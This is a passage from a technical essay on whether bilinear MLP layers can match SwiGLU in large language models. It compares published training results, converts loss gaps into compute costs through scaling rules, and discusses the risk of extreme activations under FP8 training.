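With equal data, SwiGLU's loss was 0.016 lower than the bilinear model's, and it needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the difference disappeared. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage if data are abundant.

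That conclusion depends on SwiGLU running more slowly, by roughly 6% if the two rows are consistent. Swish requires far too little arithmetic to explain this. More likely, the software applied Swish in a separate step, which moved all the hidden units in and out of memory an extra time. Programmers can combine such steps, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this might change the result. In Fedus and colleagues' runs, the bilinear model completed 3.59 steps per second and the SwiGLU model 3.53, a difference of less than 2%. The result for equal data is therefore the better guide to what a large developer would see.

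Pearce and colleagues say their findings held at all the sizes they tried, but they publish losses for only one size. They report no comparable SwiGLU models for their two larger bilinear models, which were trained on web text.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, combining SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and counted how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. With the same attention, the SwiGLU and bilinear layers were "basically the same". Also replacing softmax attention with bilinear attention increased the number of batches needed by about 4%.

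The 4% figure doesn't account for differences in parameter count or running speed. The second set of queries and keys in bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters. If computation grows in proportion, the total computation is about 14% higher. Softmax attention also ran much faster in practice because it had a specialised GPU program, and Riggs corrected for this by assuming that all models took the same time per step. However, bilinear attention could need less computation than softmax on very long texts, and he thinks better versions of it probably exist. His personal estimate for the bilinear attention variant ranges from 15% worse than softmax to 10% better.

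In Riggs's earlier runs, at about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. He doesn't believe this means that bilinear models catch up as they grow, because he started from code that other people had tuned intensively for a model of that size with softmax attention, which gave the standard design an unusual advantage in the smaller runs. He also tried a published attention variant that is supposed to need about a third less data, and it did "100% worse", perhaps because of the settings or a bug. Since a supposedly better method can fail this badly in his setup, a difference of a few percent between two layers is weak evidence in either direction.

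### What a small gap costs

Large training runs follow fairly regular curves, so we can convert a difference in loss into the extra computation that would remove it. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, describe the losses of a family of NVIDIA models with the rule

L = a · C^(−0.054),

where C is the computation used for training and a is a constant. Lowering the loss by 1% then takes 0.99^(−1/0.054) ≈ 1.20 times as much computation. They put the value of a 1% difference at 20–25% faster training.

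Applying this rule to the bilinear layer's deficit gives about 14% more computation for Shazeer's full runs and 10% for those of Fedus and colleagues. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from different models and data. For the TinyStories models, the rule gives 25%, whereas Pearce and colleagues measured 6%. The models' loss was evidently still falling much faster with extra training than the rule implies, so direct measurements, where they exist, are more trustworthy than the conversion.

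A developer can make up for the lower performance by training on more data or by using a larger model. More training data is a one-time expense, but good data may be scarce. A larger model costs more every time someone uses it. An extra 10% is a large sum for a company that spends heavily on both training and running models, though it might be acceptable for a model that the company could really explain. Riggs expects that training a model to be easier to interpret would reduce performance further. The published gaps are for language models trained only to predict text.

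### From 500 million parameters to large models

Riggs's models, with about 500 million parameters, appear to be the largest publicly described bilinear language models trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues produced the largest overall by fine-tuning the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama into a bilinear model. Later researchers have not tried larger models, and the transformer in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* has fewer than 3 million parameters.

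There is also no published scaling law (a curve fitted to models of several sizes) for bilinear transformers. Riggs estimates that only four or five people work on such models full time. If there were a hundred, he would assign a few to scaling laws, but for now he considers interpreting the models more urgent.

Without such a curve, the closest evidence comes from other activation functions. Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many MLP layers called experts but use only a few for each token.

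| Total parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU's advantage in training loss | In validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 0.42% | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 0.92% | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.99% | 0.82% |

The advantage in training loss more than doubled over a roughly 175-fold increase in computation, so testing only the smallest model would have greatly underestimated the gain for the largest. The estimated net gain for the largest model is 15–20%, even after subtracting up to 5% for SwiGLU's slower speed.

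The table shows that a gap too small to matter in one model can grow, but it doesn't predict what would happen to a bilinear layer, because squared ReLU isn't one. Suppose bilinear and SwiGLU layers are exactly equal at 500 million parameters, and a gap then opens at the table's average rate of about 0.25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. After a 10,000-fold increase, the gap would be 1%, equivalent to a difference of about 20% in computation.

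Tests on small models can rank layers in the wrong order. In *ParGLU* (2026), a 75-million-parameter model did better with squared ReLU than with SwiGLU (3.048 against 3.064), the reverse of what NVIDIA found at every size. Each figure comes from a single run, and the models differ in other ways, so scale may not be the reason. Ge and colleagues found that one version of their closed-tail gate beat SwiGLU by 0.5% in all three pairs of runs at 9 million parameters, but that is not enough evidence for developers to abandon SwiGLU. At that size, quite different gates give almost the same loss, so we should expect a bilinear layer to come close to the others whether or not it works well in large models.

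Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, argues that gated layers do well because they contain a square. When a network approximates a function of one variable, the error falls as P⁻³ for gated layers and P⁻² for ordinary MLPs, where P is the number of parameters. This result doesn't extend to bilinear layers, even though they consist entirely of products, because it concerns piecewise quadratic functions and the pieces come from the nonlinearity. A single bilinear layer with one input computes only one quadratic, ax² + bx + c, no matter how wide it is, so the error stops falling beyond a few hidden units.

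More inputs raise this ceiling considerably. A bias-free layer with 512 inputs can produce any set of interaction matrices once it has 131,328 hidden units, one for each product of two inputs, so extra width does not let it compute anything more. The models of Pearce and colleagues have 2,048 hidden units, so the ceiling is not a practical problem. Stacking layers also raises the degree of the polynomial, but a bilinear network relies on depth for complexity that a ReLU or SwiGLU network can also get from width. Experiments are needed to show whether this is a disadvantage in language modelling, and the answer could easily differ between 500 million and 50 billion parameters.

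### Large outputs and low-precision arithmetic

Large models also have numerical problems that small ones often avoid. If both factors of a bilinear unit become ten times larger, its output becomes a hundred times larger. SwiGLU's output grows nearly as fast when its gate is open. In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) blame this growth for extreme activations in the language models of Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

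Extreme values are especially harmful when developers save time and memory by training with 8-bit numbers (FP8). *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes two such formats. The more precise one has only three bits for the digits of a number, and its largest value is 448, so even the product of 22 and 22 is too large. Software can shrink all the values first, but if it shrinks them enough to fit one outlier, many ordinary values lose precision or become zero. Training can diverge as a result. The same paper reports that gated layers in general amplify outliers, as does normalising activations before each layer.

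When Jiang and colleagues trained with SwiGLU in FP8, the loss jumped after about 76,200 steps, while a run in a 16-bit format stayed stable. Capping SwiGLU's factors delayed the jumps but didn't prevent them. Their replacement for SwiGLU, PowLU, grows almost linearly for very large inputs and made training more stable. But in scaling experiments with 26 million to 368 million active parameters, the curves for PowLU and SwiGLU nearly coincided. The practical difference between them appeared only in longer and larger runs, and nobody has tried bilinear layers in runs like that.

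Bilinear layers would probably have at least as much trouble. A SwiGLU unit can produce a huge output only if its gate input is large and positive, whereas a bilinear unit can also do so when that input is large and negative. No published bilinear run is reported to have failed this way, but those runs were small. When a reader asked how he prevented exploding gradients, Riggs answered that most standard weight initialisations should be enough, and that his models also normalise their activations.

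Some of the remedies would also weaken the case for using bilinear layers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, describes how SwiGLU experts can produce very large outputs even when weight decay keeps their weights small. The developers preferred to clip the activations, replacing any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. They found that this did almost no harm because normal activations rarely reach the limit. But clipping is an elementwise nonlinearity, so a clipped bilinear layer has exact interaction matrices only for inputs that keep every hidden unit within the limit. Other inputs are likely to be unusual ones, which weight-based analysis is supposed to cover.

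Fixed rescaling avoids this problem. If we divide a row of W by 10 and multiply the matching column of P by 10, the hidden unit shrinks but the layer computes the same function, so its bilinear tensor doesn't change. This helps with units that are always large, but less with units that are only occasionally large. Where clipping is necessary, we can at least use the weights to find which units it could affect. The absolute value of the factor w·x is at most |w||x|, and normalisation fixes the length of x. If |w||x| and |v||x| are both below the limit, clipping the two factors never changes that unit.
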